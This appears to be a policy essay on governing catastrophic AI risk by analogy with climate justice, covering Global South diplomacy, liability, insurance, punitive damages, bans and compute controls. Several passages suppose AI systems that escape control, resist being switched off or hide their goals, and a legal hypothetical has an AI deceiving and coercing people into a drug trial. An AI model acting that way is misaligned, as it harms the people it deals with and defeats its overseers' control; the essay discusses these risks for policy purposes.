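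In August 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to create two bodies in which poorer countries have a real role: a scientific panel on AI, with 40 members from around the world, and a yearly dialogue among governments. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Poorer countries want independent evidence about AI. But the panel is not allowed to cover military uses, and it summarises research without telling governments what to do.

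In its statement at the first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, the South Centre called AI a development issue and made seven requests, including a global fund for AI infrastructure, control over national data, compulsory technology transfer and support for open-source models. The last request, for a part in designing safety approaches and tests, is the only one that mentions safety, and the statement doesn't mention catastrophe.

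Campaigners in these countries are angrier, but mainly about domination rather than extinction. A joint statement by two civil society networks, issued before the dialogue and published by CIPESA (2026), describes AI as reinforcing "the neocolonial structures of development". This complaint has the same historical roots as climate justice. It leads to demands for a share of the technology and a say in the rules, which countries that develop AI could meet without making any model safer.

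Small islands have not made AI risk their cause. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Strengthen Climate Resilience in Small Island Developing States*, a session at the Global Sustainable Islands Summit in April 2026, presented AI as a way to help understaffed governments write funding proposals and report on projects. An official in Kiribati who has to complete a long application for climate money has good reason to want this help. Small states already cooperate on AI. In 2024 Singapore and Rwanda published a guide to adopting and governing AI at home for a forum of more than a hundred countries with small populations, but the guide doesn't try to restrain developers abroad.

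Abungu and colleagues were therefore largely right about the story. It is harder to tell whether the story has had the effect they feared, because governments have not yet negotiated a binding treaty on frontier AI that poorer countries could weaken. The strongest resistance to rules has come from the US government, which would have resisted them whatever Nigeria or Pakistan thought.

### A different story

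Abungu was also a lead author of a later paper written to give these governments reasons to worry, *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), for the Canadian think tank CIGI. It describes six dangers: a harsher economy, deadlier wars, lasting dictatorship, mass manipulation, the erosion of local cultures, and systems that escape control and could kill large numbers of people, perhaps everyone.

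Five of the six would visibly hurt particular countries, which makes them a better basis for a coalition than extinction. The economic one is probably the most promising. Many poorer countries have grown by selling cheap labour, but companies in rich countries that now pay for call centres and computer support abroad may replace them with AI at home. Well over a million people in the Philippines work in that industry. If many of them lost their jobs within a few years, they would form a distinct group of victims with votes and a government to speak for them.

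A coalition formed to protect jobs might do little to prevent catastrophe, though. It would want compensation, retraining and perhaps taxes on AI services, and a developer could pay for all of these while building more dangerous models. The CIGI paper discusses the dangers together but doesn't show that concern about one leads to action on another. The best argument for a link is that AOSIS members also started from local damage, and ended up demanding limits on everyone's emissions because nothing else would have saved them. A Filipino call-centre worker who wants her job back might likewise want slower AI development, but her government could decide to own some of the AI instead.

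### Why AI may never have an AOSIS

The cost of organising is not the obstacle to an AI equivalent of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), which has managed without a fixed budget or a permanent secretariat. Most countries could also easily claim moral standing, since they have no frontier AI developer and so, like Tuvalu with climate change, bear little responsibility for the danger.

It is much harder to say who would join a similar coalition on AI. In 1989 anyone could identify from a map the countries that rising seas might erase. Seid told Delgado and Fraser that the islands' weaknesses are "so consistent" across the Pacific, the Caribbean and Africa. The risk of an AI catastrophe that killed everyone would give Belgium the same grievance as Vanuatu, and a smaller disaster might hit whichever country happened to run the affected software. Countries with few hospitals are more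 vulnerable to engineered epidemics, but they are also more vulnerable to natural ones, so their governments may prefer to ask for hospitals rather than join.

AI has also caused no damage as visible as a flooded coast. Australia took the Medicare breach to the UN, but the breach's visible trace was a test file on a server. Island leaders could point to salt in their wells while scientists were still refining their forecasts. A foreign minister who warns of losing control of AI has to rely on forecasts alone, and experts disagree about those far more than climate scientists disagree about sea level.

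Above all, poorer countries want AI. When Tuvalu asks Germany to close a coal plant, Tuvalu gives up nothing. If Tuvalu asked OpenAI to delay a model, its own teachers and nurses would also wait longer for the model, and its neighbours might accuse it of helping rich countries keep the technology to themselves. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping shows that governments already suspect rich countries of this.

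AOSIS also had a negotiation to influence. Its delegates could bracket a sentence in a draft treaty to show that they had not accepted it, and other governments had to deal with their objection. The UN dialogue on AI ends with a summary by its chairs, not a negotiated text, so small states have no draft wording to block.

One campaign suggests that small states can gain influence over AI despite these obstacles. Poorer and smaller countries have led much of the push for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which use sensors and software to choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. In February 2023 Costa Rica brought Latin American and Caribbean governments together to call for binding rules, and Caribbean leaders issued their own declaration that September. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution to continue work on the issue, with three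 against. The victims of such weapons are easy to picture, and a country can give the weapons up without losing civilian uses of AI such as cheap tutoring or medical advice. Even so, the campaign had not produced a treaty by the end of 2024, and the countries with the most advanced weapons have been the most reluctant.

### Signs that one is forming

A shared numerical limit would be stronger evidence of an AI counterpart to AOSIS than speeches about fairness, which many governments already make. The islands' 1.5°C limit gave ministers a specific demand to accept or refuse. An AI bloc would need an equivalent, such as a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe or a level of capability that no developer may pass without outside tests. The capability limit is the more likely choice, because nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe as reliably as temperature.

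A bloc that was serious about catastrophe would also accept some disadvantages for its own members. If a group of African or Pacific governments supported delaying a model that their own citizens wanted to use, their position would be hard to explain as a bid for access. An open break with India or China within the developing countries' group would be equally strong evidence of seriousness, since AOSIS had to disagree in public with oil exporters and large emitters before it could win anything separate from them.

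Another sign to watch for is whether many poorer countries join Finland and Norway's proposal for testing before release and help rewrite it. If they do, it could become something like the High Ambition Coalition. Otherwise it will remain a rich countries' project. Governments could also ask the scientific panel for a special report on loss of control and quote it in negotiations, much as the islands used the expert review before Paris. A request to the International Court of Justice for an opinion on AI would be another sign, and Vanuatu's example suggests that a few determined students might be enough to start one.

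On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on governments to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Poorer countries will have to decide what to ask for in it. If their drafts include funds, training and open models but no limits on what developers may build, then the view of AI as a development issue will have prevailed, at least for now.

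## Where the comparison fails: extinction

Poorer countries could ask for a compensation fund as part of a global framework on AI. The fund would help after a blackout or an epidemic, but not after human extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the money. Most of climate justice assumes that the victims, or at least some of their compatriots, will still be alive to be compensated.

### What needs survivors

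Extinction would remove, all at once, the people and institutions that make compensation and recovery possible. After a cyclone, Vanuatu still has a government that can make a claim, the historical emitters still have money, and the courts are open. Families can rebuild further from the shore, scientists can study the storm, and diplomats who got too little at one conference can try again at the next.

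Disasters short of extinction would also leave some harm uncompensated. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, an American law professor, calls a harm "practically non-compensable" if the victims can't bring a lawsuit or can't collect the money. This includes extinction, disasters that stop the legal system from working, and disasters that cost more than anyone could insure. Weil understands that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a policy of that size would cover about 1,000 deaths.

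| Disaster | Someone to claim | Someone able to pay | A working court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | Yes | Yes, with the largest policies | Yes |
| 1 million deaths | Yes | For a small part of the loss | Yes |
| Worldwide collapse of government | Yes | No | No |
| Extinction | No | No | No |

Adaptation to an extinction risk would have to happen entirely in advance. A town can raise its sea wall after each bad flood, but a country has to stock masks and vaccines before an engineered epidemic starts. Those stocks might keep a disaster from causing extinction, which makes them a form of prevention. Nobody knows what comparable defense would work against an AI system that could kill everyone and resisted being switched off.

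Governments have also learned from their failures on climate. The Kyoto Protocol set targets for too few countries, and eighteen years later governments adopted the Paris Agreement. The delay did a lot of damage, but they could still try again. If an AI treaty failed to prevent extinction, nobody would be left to negotiate another. Governments can learn from early incidents like the Medicare breach if dangerous systems fail in small ways before they fail in large ones.

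### What a 1% chance would cost

Suppose a government lets a company release a system that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If a hundred worlds took the same gamble, on average one would lose all eight billion of its people and the rest would lose nobody. The expected deaths are the average per world, which is 80 million. A country of one million people would have 10,000 expected deaths.

At a uniform price of $100,000 a life, the government would owe that country $1 billion and the whole world $8 trillion before the release, or $1,000 for every person on Earth. Generative AI companies would need about forty years to earn $8 trillion at their present rate.

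A fund that compensates victims after the harm would never pay out for extinction, however much money it had. If an AI system had a one in a hundred chance of causing extinction, then in ninety-nine cases there would be no deaths to compensate, and in the other there would be nobody left to receive the money. A company that expects to pay only for harm that has occurred can therefore leave the risk of extinction out of its costs.

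The sums are easy to work out but very hard to defend, because they depend on two numbers that nobody agrees on.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Total at $100,000 a life | Total at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 8,000 | $800 million | $80 billion |
| 1% | 80 million | $8 trillion | $800 trillion |
| 10% | 800 million | $80 trillion | $8,000 trillion |

Pricing each life at the American figure of $10 million would raise the bill for a 1% chance of extinction to more than six years of world output. Regulators usually base such prices on what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying, so the figure rises with income. If the price followed income, a death in Malawi would cost much less than one in Ohio. A uniform price avoids this, but somebody has to choose it, and Americans would find a price as low as $100,000 insulting.

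Weil points out that American courts tend to award less than the regulators' figure, largely because they leave out what a life was worth to the person who lost it. They mostly count losses to other people, such as a family's lost income. Taken literally, that approach would put the damage from extinction at close to zero, since no relatives would survive.

Even a generous price would cover only people alive now. Some philosophers think the greatest loss in extinction would be the generations that never came to exist, in which case $8 trillion is far too little. Others think nobody is wronged by not being born. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss is also a disputed method, as Häggström warned.

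It is also unclear what the payment would buy. It looks a bit like danger money, except that miners who receive danger money have agreed to the risk, and the endangered countries have not. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice holds that a state which breaches a duty must still perform it. If the same is true of AI, a country developing it could not buy permission to endanger other countries by paying them first.

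The calculation is more useful for deciding how much to spend on safety than for deciding how much anyone owes. If $100 billion of safety work cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5%, it would avoid $4 trillion of expected loss, even at the low price.

### Paying before anything happens

Governments often act as insurers of last resort, but they could not pay after extinction either. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, therefore puts the emphasis on what developers pay beforehand. The scheme would work roughly like this:

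1. A government agency estimates how bad various AI disasters would be.
2. It surveys experts, including the developers, on how likely each disaster is with a model of a given size.
3. Anyone who trains a model above a set size pays a fee based on the estimated risk.
4. The agency spends the money on things such as safety research, which should lower the risk and so the fees.

Developers would have reason to play down the danger. Trout would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays respondents more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. A respondent who expects most of the others to be honest earns the most by being honest too. Most respondents would be independent experts, and the agency could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

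This might produce honest estimates, but honest experts can still be wrong. Weather forecasters improve because they find out every day whether it rained. Nobody will ever be able to check a forecast of extinction against past extinctions, so the fee would be only as accurate as the experts' guesses.

Trout suggests sharing out the research money with a formula that favours projects with many backers. The government would add nothing if one developer gave a project $4 million, but it would add $12 million if four developers gave $1 million each. The idea is that research several competitors will pay for probably helps all of them.

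The fees would go to one country's agency and then largely back to its AI industry, so a farmer in Bangladesh would get a safer world but no money. That may be acceptable, since precaution is the first thing developers owe the people they endanger. A bigger problem is that the agency might count only its own country's deaths. If an American agency did this, the expected loss from a 1% risk would fall from $8 trillion to about $320 billion. Vulnerable countries would therefore need a say in the agency's first step, before it set a fee.

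Private insurers could also charge developers in advance, but not for extinction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) acknowledges that no commercial insurer can cover extinction, but argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of it, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. Even the smaller catastrophes are hard to insure. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers are excluding AI from their policies, and recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme like the one for American nuclear accidents. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) caution that capping liability, as that model does, does not limit the actual harm.

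Catastrophe bonds, like the one that paid Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa, would bring in investors' money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates that five leading developers could each pay about $10 million a year. Investors would want a return of 10–14%, so the combined $50 million a year would support bonds worth $350–500 million. The market might later grow to $3–5 billion. Even the initial $500 million is only one sixteen-thousandth of $8 trillion.

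The bonds would need a verifiable trigger, such as a court ruling or an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources. They would also need an independent safety index, so that careless developers paid more. AI Frontiers suggests that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, governments would learn that the risk was higher than they had assumed.

Bond prices could reveal the likelihood of disasters that investors expect to survive, but not of extinction. An investor who promises to pay after extinction won't be alive to miss the money, and so could sell the promise for almost nothing. The bonds therefore help prevent extinction only if the precautions that investors reward against lesser disasters also work against the worst case. Closer monitoring of AI agents probably would, but a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a pathogen would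 do little about a system that hides its goals.

### Making near misses expensive

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging companies for the risk of extinction through lawsuits over smaller accidents. If an accident could have been far worse, a court would award punitive damages on top of compensation. In Weil's main example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill. The company did not intend this, but it also had no good reason to be sure that the system would never do anything worse.

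A follow-up article by Weil, *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for what each victim should receive:

*punitive damages = uninsurable risk × (victim's loss ÷ everyone's compensable loss) × (link for this injury ÷ average link)*

The uninsurable risk is the harm that the company could never pay for, multiplied by the probability a reasonable person would have given it when the company trained or released the system. The link, which Weil calls elasticity, measures how far precautions against the injury would also reduce that risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the uninsurable risk, the link is 1. If they reduce the uninsurable risk by only a tenth, the link is 0.2.

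Suppose the system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. At $100,000 a life, the uninsurable risk would be $800 million. If a hundred patients each lost $200,000 and all the injuries were equally linked to that risk, each patient would get $8 million in punitive damages as well as the $200,000.

Damages of $800 million are right only if the near miss was bound to happen. Weil suggests that courts could mostly just add up the compensable harm the system had done. But if the fault had only a one-in-ten chance of causing such a near miss, a company deciding whether to release the system would expect to pay a tenth of that amount on average. To charge the company for the whole risk, the court would have to multiply the damages by ten.

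Damages for larger risks would quickly exceed what any company could pay. At $10 million a life, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction comes to $80 billion, eight times the largest insurance policies. A 1% chance comes to $800 trillion, but if $80 billion would already bankrupt a company, the larger bill would deter it no more than the smaller one. Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, which would bring in a more cautious decision-maker, but insurers can also pay only a limited amount.

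The law would have to change as well. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil finds no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't happen. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely to make the change than judges. Trout objects that the damages might violate the constitutional right to due process, that juries' estimates would vary wildly, and that companies might decide that investing in good lawyers is safer than investing in safety research. Weil answers that juries only need to be right on average, which is reasonable if there are dozens of cases but less so if there are one or two.

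The most serious problem is that there may be no near misses. Weil acknowledges this, and writes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks if warning shots are unlikely. A system capable of killing everyone might behave perfectly until it was ready to act. Companies might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. The link in Weil's formula is meant to discourage this, but someone would have to measure it.

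The money would go to whoever was hurt in the near miss. If the drug trial took place in Boston, the patients could become rich while people in Tuvalu, who had faced the same one-in-a-million chance of dying, received nothing. Tuvaluans would still benefit if the threat of damages made companies more careful. Occasionally the victim might be another country. Australia lost little in the Medicare breach, but under the formula a small loss can carry large punitive damages if there are few other victims. An American court would first have to accept that the fault that led OpenAI's agent into a statistics portal could have led to something much worse.

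### Prohibition

When money can't put something right, an American or English judge can order a person to stop instead. A ban on building certain AI systems would work the same way. It wouldn't require putting a price on a life, or depend on anyone surviving to be compensated.

A ban needs a clear line between allowed and forbidden systems, a way to catch anyone who crosses it, and enforcement in every country where someone could build a forbidden system. In the AXRP interview, Weil doubts that American politics would allow a ban and thinks that enforcing it worldwide would be "extraordinarily difficult". But Weil describes a case that liability can't deal with, in which a company releases a system that seems safe given everything anyone could know, and the system kills everyone. Weil doesn't think any policy short of an outright ban would solve that.

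A ban would also stop systems that would have turned out harmless, and patients would die who might have lived with earlier treatments. But a ban has one large advantage over the alternatives, because governments can lift it if it proves unnecessary. They could also make it conditional and let a developer go ahead once outside experts agreed that the risk was below a set limit. International law already requires precaution, which supports acting before the danger is proven, though not necessarily a ban.

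### Do the developers share everyone's fate?

A coal executive in Texas can expect to live comfortably through warming that floods Tuvalu, but an AI executive in San Francisco would die along with everyone else if AI caused human extinction. AI developers and vulnerable countries therefore have a common interest that emitters and islanders never had, which is probably the most hopeful difference between the two problems.

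The common interest is weaker than it looks, because each developer bears only a tiny part of the loss. Weil imagines a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. If it has 10,000 employees, the risk to them is 0.01 expected deaths, so the gamble looks excellent to the company. Weil calls it a bad bet for the world. That is right if a life is valued at $10 million, because the expected loss is $80 billion and the expected profit is only $50 billion. But if a life is valued at $100,000, the expected loss falls to $800 million, and the bet looks good for the world too, even before counting the benefits to customers.

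Countries are in a similar position. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so it would suffer about 4% of the deaths, but it could keep much of the gain from AI. If it weighed gains against deaths in the same way as the rest of the world but counted only its own, then:

*highest risk it would accept ÷ highest risk the world would accept = its share of the gain ÷ its share of the deaths*

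If the United States kept half of the gain, it would accept a risk of extinction 12.5 times as high as the world would. For example, it would accept a 1.25% chance where the world would accept 0.1%. The other 96% of people, who would also die, have a fair complaint about that difference. Still, self-interest would limit the risk the United States accepts, whereas a cold country that expects to gain from moderate warming has no selfish reason to stop before the gains run out.

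Even an American government that cared only about its own citizens should worry about a 1% chance of extinction. That means 3.2 million expected American deaths, about eight times as many as the country suffered in the Second World War. If officials believed that estimate, they would hardly need vulnerable nations such as Tuvalu to persuade them to reduce the risk.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil, asks how much of the danger comes from companies ignoring harm to others and how much from companies misjudging the risk to themselves. The higher the real risk, the more of the problem is misjudgement. Claims of justice are good at exposing disregard for others, because they make a government count people it would prefer to leave out. They help much less when a government has counted everyone but got the probability wrong. To correct that error, vulnerable countries would do better to pay for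 independent tests and publish the results.

### Tuvalu without land

Money also can't repair some losses short of extinction. If the sea covers Tuvalu, no payment will bring back the islands or the graves on them. *Tuvalu's national labour migration policy ten years on* (Bedford, 2026) gives the country's estimated population in 2026 as 9,420. Tuvalu is already preparing for the legal and practical consequences of losing its land.

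In 2023 Tuvalu and Australia signed the Falepili Union, a treaty that came into force in August 2024. In *Treaty text Falepili Union*, published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), both countries recognise that Tuvalu's statehood and sovereignty will continue despite rising seas. Tuvaluans can live, work and study in Australia and use its health services. If asked, Australia will help Tuvalu respond to a major natural disaster, an international health emergency or a military attack.

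In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before making any security or defence arrangement with another country, including on ports, telecommunications and energy. Some Tuvaluans see this as an infringement of their sovereignty. Tuvalu is planning for the next century, but either country can end the treaty with twelve months' notice. The treaty also bars both countries from taking a dispute to court.

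Australia offers Tuvaluans 280 visas a year, so moving the present population would take more than thirty years. In the first ballot in 2025, 8,750 people registered, more than half of Tuvalu's citizens. But McAdam (2026), in *Mobility provisions in recent Australia–Pacific bilateral agreements*, warns against reading this as a decision to leave. Registration cost A$25, the visa doesn't oblige anyone to move, and many people may want to go for a few years to work or study. Asylum Insight's *Australia-Tuvalu Falepili Union and the Future of Climate Mobility* reports that the first group arrived in December 2025.

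Tuvalu's prime minister, Feleti Teo, told a meeting at the Antalya conference that "we are not planning to abandon our homeland", according to PINA's *Tuvalu rejects abandoning homeland, calls for climate protection and energy investment* (2026). His priority is to let people stay by building coastal defences and reclaiming land from the sea.

The International Court of Justice's climate opinion gave Tuvalu some support. Lawyers traditionally expect a state to have territory, people and a government. The Court held that if an established state lost one of these, it "would not necessarily" lose its statehood. Another Verfassungsblog article on the opinion notes that the Court gave no reasons, but that two months earlier the International Law Commission had clearly favoured continued statehood even for a state that lost all its territory. The Court also found that countries need not redraw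 their maritime boundaries as the coast retreats. Tuvalu could therefore keep its fishing waters, where licences bring in a large part of its government's income.

If Tuvalu lost all its land, it could still have citizens in Brisbane, an elected government, an income and a seat at the UN, and it could still sue. The loss would be terrible, and compensation can fail as a remedy long before extinction because money can't fully replace a country. But the claimant would survive. After extinction, there would be no people or government left to carry on the state, and no neighbouring country to take anyone in.

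### Does climate change have an extinction problem too?

Climate change could also turn out much worse than expected. The planet may be more sensitive to carbon dioxide than most models estimate, or warming may set off changes that cause further warming, such as the release of methane from thawing ground. The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that a small chance of extreme warming could matter more in a cost calculation than all the more likely outcomes combined. A compensation fund would not help after heat and famine had caused a worldwide collapse. Climate justice therefore has the same limitation as AI for this part of the danger, which only emissions cuts can address.

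In 2020 Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, at about one in a thousand from climate change and one in ten from AI. These are personal estimates, and many researchers would put the figure for AI far lower. Still, most of the expected harm from climate change would leave survivors, whereas Weil thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. Extreme warming would also take decades to arrive, which leaves time to change course.

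In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, Singh and Vale reject the idea that existential risk affects everyone equally. They argue that whether a risk counts as existential depends on exposure and vulnerability as well as on the hazard itself. They point to autonomous weapons used in countries such as Libya, call-centre workers in the Philippines who may lose their jobs to chatbots, and the mining and electronic waste caused by AI. In their view, these dangers already match the imagined catastrophes in size and moral importance, but receive less attention because they are less exciting.

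"Existential" is too strong a word for these harms. A call-centre worker who loses her job has suffered a serious harm, but she can still protest, retrain or claim compensation, so the ordinary tools of climate justice suit her case. Singh and Vale are more convincing about how a catastrophe might develop. An engineered virus that starts in a city with no testing laboratory could spread for weeks, perhaps worldwide, before anyone noticed. Paying for a laboratory there would protect Berlin as well as the city itself.

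Which countries are most vulnerable also depends on the danger. Tuvalu is among the countries most exposed to rising seas, but its isolation kept Covid-19 out until 2022. In a worse epidemic, remote islands might be among the last places where anyone died. An AI agreement that copied the climate list of vulnerable countries would send some of its help to the wrong countries.

### Disasters that leave survivors

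Many AI disasters would fall well short of extinction. After a blackout, an attack on hospitals or an epidemic that killed 50,000 people, victims could prove their losses and companies could pay for at least part of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model law that would make frontier developers strictly liable in such cases. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that developers could insure one another through a jointly owned company, backed by bonds and government money. Insurance, levies and no-fault payments can all work for these disasters, as they do for nuclear accidents and oil spills.

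Vulnerable countries should be careful about what they give up in exchange for compensation funds. In the Paris climate negotiations, small island states accepted wording that ruled out liability, and the fund that eventually followed has been tiny. A country that develops AI might offer a generous accident fund if others stopped asking for limits on what its companies can build. The fund would pay for damage such as blackouts, but everyone would still face the risk of extinction, which no fund can cover.

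## Where the comparison fails: few sources instead of many

If no fund can cover extinction, we have to rely on prevention, and the best way to prevent a harm depends partly on how many people can cause it. Warming results from billions of acts, such as driving to work or heating a house, none of which changes the climate much. But a single AI project could cause a catastrophe on its own.

### The total and the weakest participant

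Ten farms lie behind a dyke, and each farmer maintains one stretch of it. If one farmer neglects his stretch, the sea floods all ten farms, however high the other nine have built theirs. If one of them shirked while they were bailing rainwater out of a shared field, the other nine could make up for it by working a little harder.

The economist Scott Barrett draws this distinction in *Why cooperate?* (2007). Solving some shared problems depends on the combined efforts of all states, and solving others on the states that contribute least. An earlier chapter by Barrett, in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), uses cutting greenhouse gases as an example of a total-effort problem and wiping out a disease as an example of a weakest-participant one. As long as smallpox survived anywhere, countries that had got rid of it decades earlier still had to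 vaccinate. Monaco emits too little to affect the climate, as Anomaly (2009) points out in a review of the 2007 book, but a careless AI laboratory there could affect everyone.

Barrett's third type needs only one country to act, as when a single space agency diverts an asteroid. Some AI safety research is like this, because a reliable way to control a powerful system only has to be discovered once. But the discovery would protect people only if even the most careless developer used it.

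Suppose there are five frontier developers. Four are careful and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, while the fifth has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is:

*joint risk = 1 − (0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.95) = 5.4%*

Five developers with a 1.1% risk each would produce the same total, but the table shows that improvements would then work very differently.

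| | Four at 0.1%, one at 5% | Five at 1.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody improves | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Four developers halve their risk | 5.2% | 3.3% |
| Only the fifth halves its risk | 2.9% | 4.9% |
| All five halve their risk | 2.7% | 2.7% |

If five developers each posed a similar, small risk of causing a catastrophe, AI risk would work much like climate change. The total risk would be nearly the sum of the individual risks, so it would hardly matter which developer reduced its own by a given amount. The least safe developer would account for most of the total only if the developers' risks differed a lot, and nobody can yet measure how much they differ.

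Even in the unequal case, the careful four can still help slightly. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) uses the term "weaker-link" for such intermediate problems, where the smallest contribution matters most but the others count too. The four would make no difference if a single flaw caused every failure. Suppose all five use the same training method, and it goes wrong for the careful developers only when it would also go wrong for the careless one. The joint risk is then 5%, whatever the careful four do.

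This is another reason not to give latecomers lighter safety duties. If the careless fifth developer were a newcomer in a poorer country, the most useful effort would have to come from there. Others could help, as outsiders did in the smallpox campaign by supporting the countries where the disease remained. According to the chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, those countries paid two-thirds of the cost of eliminating smallpox within their borders, and about $100 million came from abroad. Eradication was worth about $1.35 billion a year to the world, yet the voluntary donations were "miserly" and the effort nearly failed. But the careless AI developer may just as well be a rich company, in which case ordering it to stop would matter more than funding it.

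### Trading tonnes and trading chips

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, so governments can let emitters trade. If cutting emissions is expensive for a German steelworks, it can pay a Polish power station to cut the same amount instead.

The same amount of computation carries more risk in some laboratories than in others. Suppose each of the five developers has a permit for the same amount of computing power, and each developer's risk is proportional to the amount it uses. If the four careful developers each sell half of their permit to the careless fifth, total computing power stays the same. But the fifth now has three times as much, so its risk triples to 15% and the joint risk rises to about 15.2%. The careless developer might well be the highest bidder, because it spends less on safety. A cap on the world's computing power would resemble a carbon budget,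 but it would limit the danger reliably only if permits also depended on how each developer worked.

### What few sources make easier

Having few sources makes it easier to find out who caused an accident, as in the Medicare breach, and gives inspectors fewer places to visit. Belfield argues that international oversight of frontier AI could concentrate on five to ten companies, because training a frontier model takes huge data centres and a regular supply of advanced chips. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the main international list of nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Inspectors might not need to see what a company is computing. In one scheme Belfield describes, they send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run.

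Small groups also make lasting agreements more easily. No world police force can punish a country that cheats, so the other members have to do it themselves. Barrett gives the example of an agreement between the United States and Canada to clean up the Great Lakes. If Canada cheats, the United States can start polluting again, and Canada has good reason to believe it would. Among two hundred countries, the same threat is much less believable, because a country that pollutes more to punish one cheat also harms itself and everyone who kept the agreement. When the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, most of the other members carried on without it.

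An agreement among only a few countries can still fail. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proved that the largest group able to sustain full cooperation can range from fewer than three countries to two hundred or more, depending on the problem. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have the advantage of involving only two countries, but the obvious punishment for cheating would be to start racing again, which would endanger both.

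### What few sources make harder

Countries don't gain much power over their rivals by burning more coal, but a country that got far ahead in AI might gain a large military advantage. Rival countries therefore have reason to fear falling behind, even if they would all prefer to go slowly.

Nuclear testing shows how rivalry can undermine a pause. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American defence research organisation CNA, describes how the nuclear powers rushed through many tests in the seven months before their 1958 moratorium began. The moratorium lasted nearly three years, while negotiators tried to agree on a permanent ban but had doubts about verification and faced pressure at home to resume testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. If governments announced a pause on training frontier models several months in advance, developers would probably rush to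 finish their largest training runs before it began.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI than for emissions or bombs. Scientists can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use and check the estimate against air measurements, and seismometers can detect a large underground explosion on another continent. Satellite images can show a data centre, but not whether it is training a dangerous system or running online shops.

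AI also leaves much less time to act. A government that regrets approving a coal plant can close it ten years later and still prevent most of the plant's lifetime emissions. An AI system that escaped its developer's control might do its worst damage within days.

### Old emissions and old models

Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, so a historical emitter's past emissions are still part of the problem. If every country stopped emitting tomorrow, the world would stay about as warm as it is now for centuries, and the sea around Tuvalu would keep rising.

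AI risk depends much more on what developers are doing now. If the careless fifth developer shut down tonight, the joint risk for the coming year would fall from 5.4% to 0.4%, however reckless the company had been before. Its old models would matter mainly for what they had made possible. Unlike a claim against a historical emitter, a claim against a developer country therefore can't rely on damage that is still accumulating. It has to rest on the risk the country imposed, the benefits it kept or the dangerous work it enabled.

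That doesn't make delay harmless. A risk of 5.4% a year comes to about 42% over ten years if nobody reduces it. If the fifth developer halved its risk at the start, the ten-year risk would be about 25%.

Downloadable models are the main exception, because they remain in circulation. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that once other people have copied a model, its developer can't withdraw it or monitor what they do with it. Users can also remove its safeguards. Each release therefore adds to a stock that nobody can recall. Unlike carbon dioxide, though, an old model can become less dangerous as defences improve. For example, once a hospital fixes a weakness in its software, a model can no longer exploit it.

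### How long will the sources stay few?

One test is how far the best downloadable models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each downloadable model to the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on a set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

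The table compares this result with AISI's and with findings listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source and date | Ability tested | Lag of the best downloadable models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

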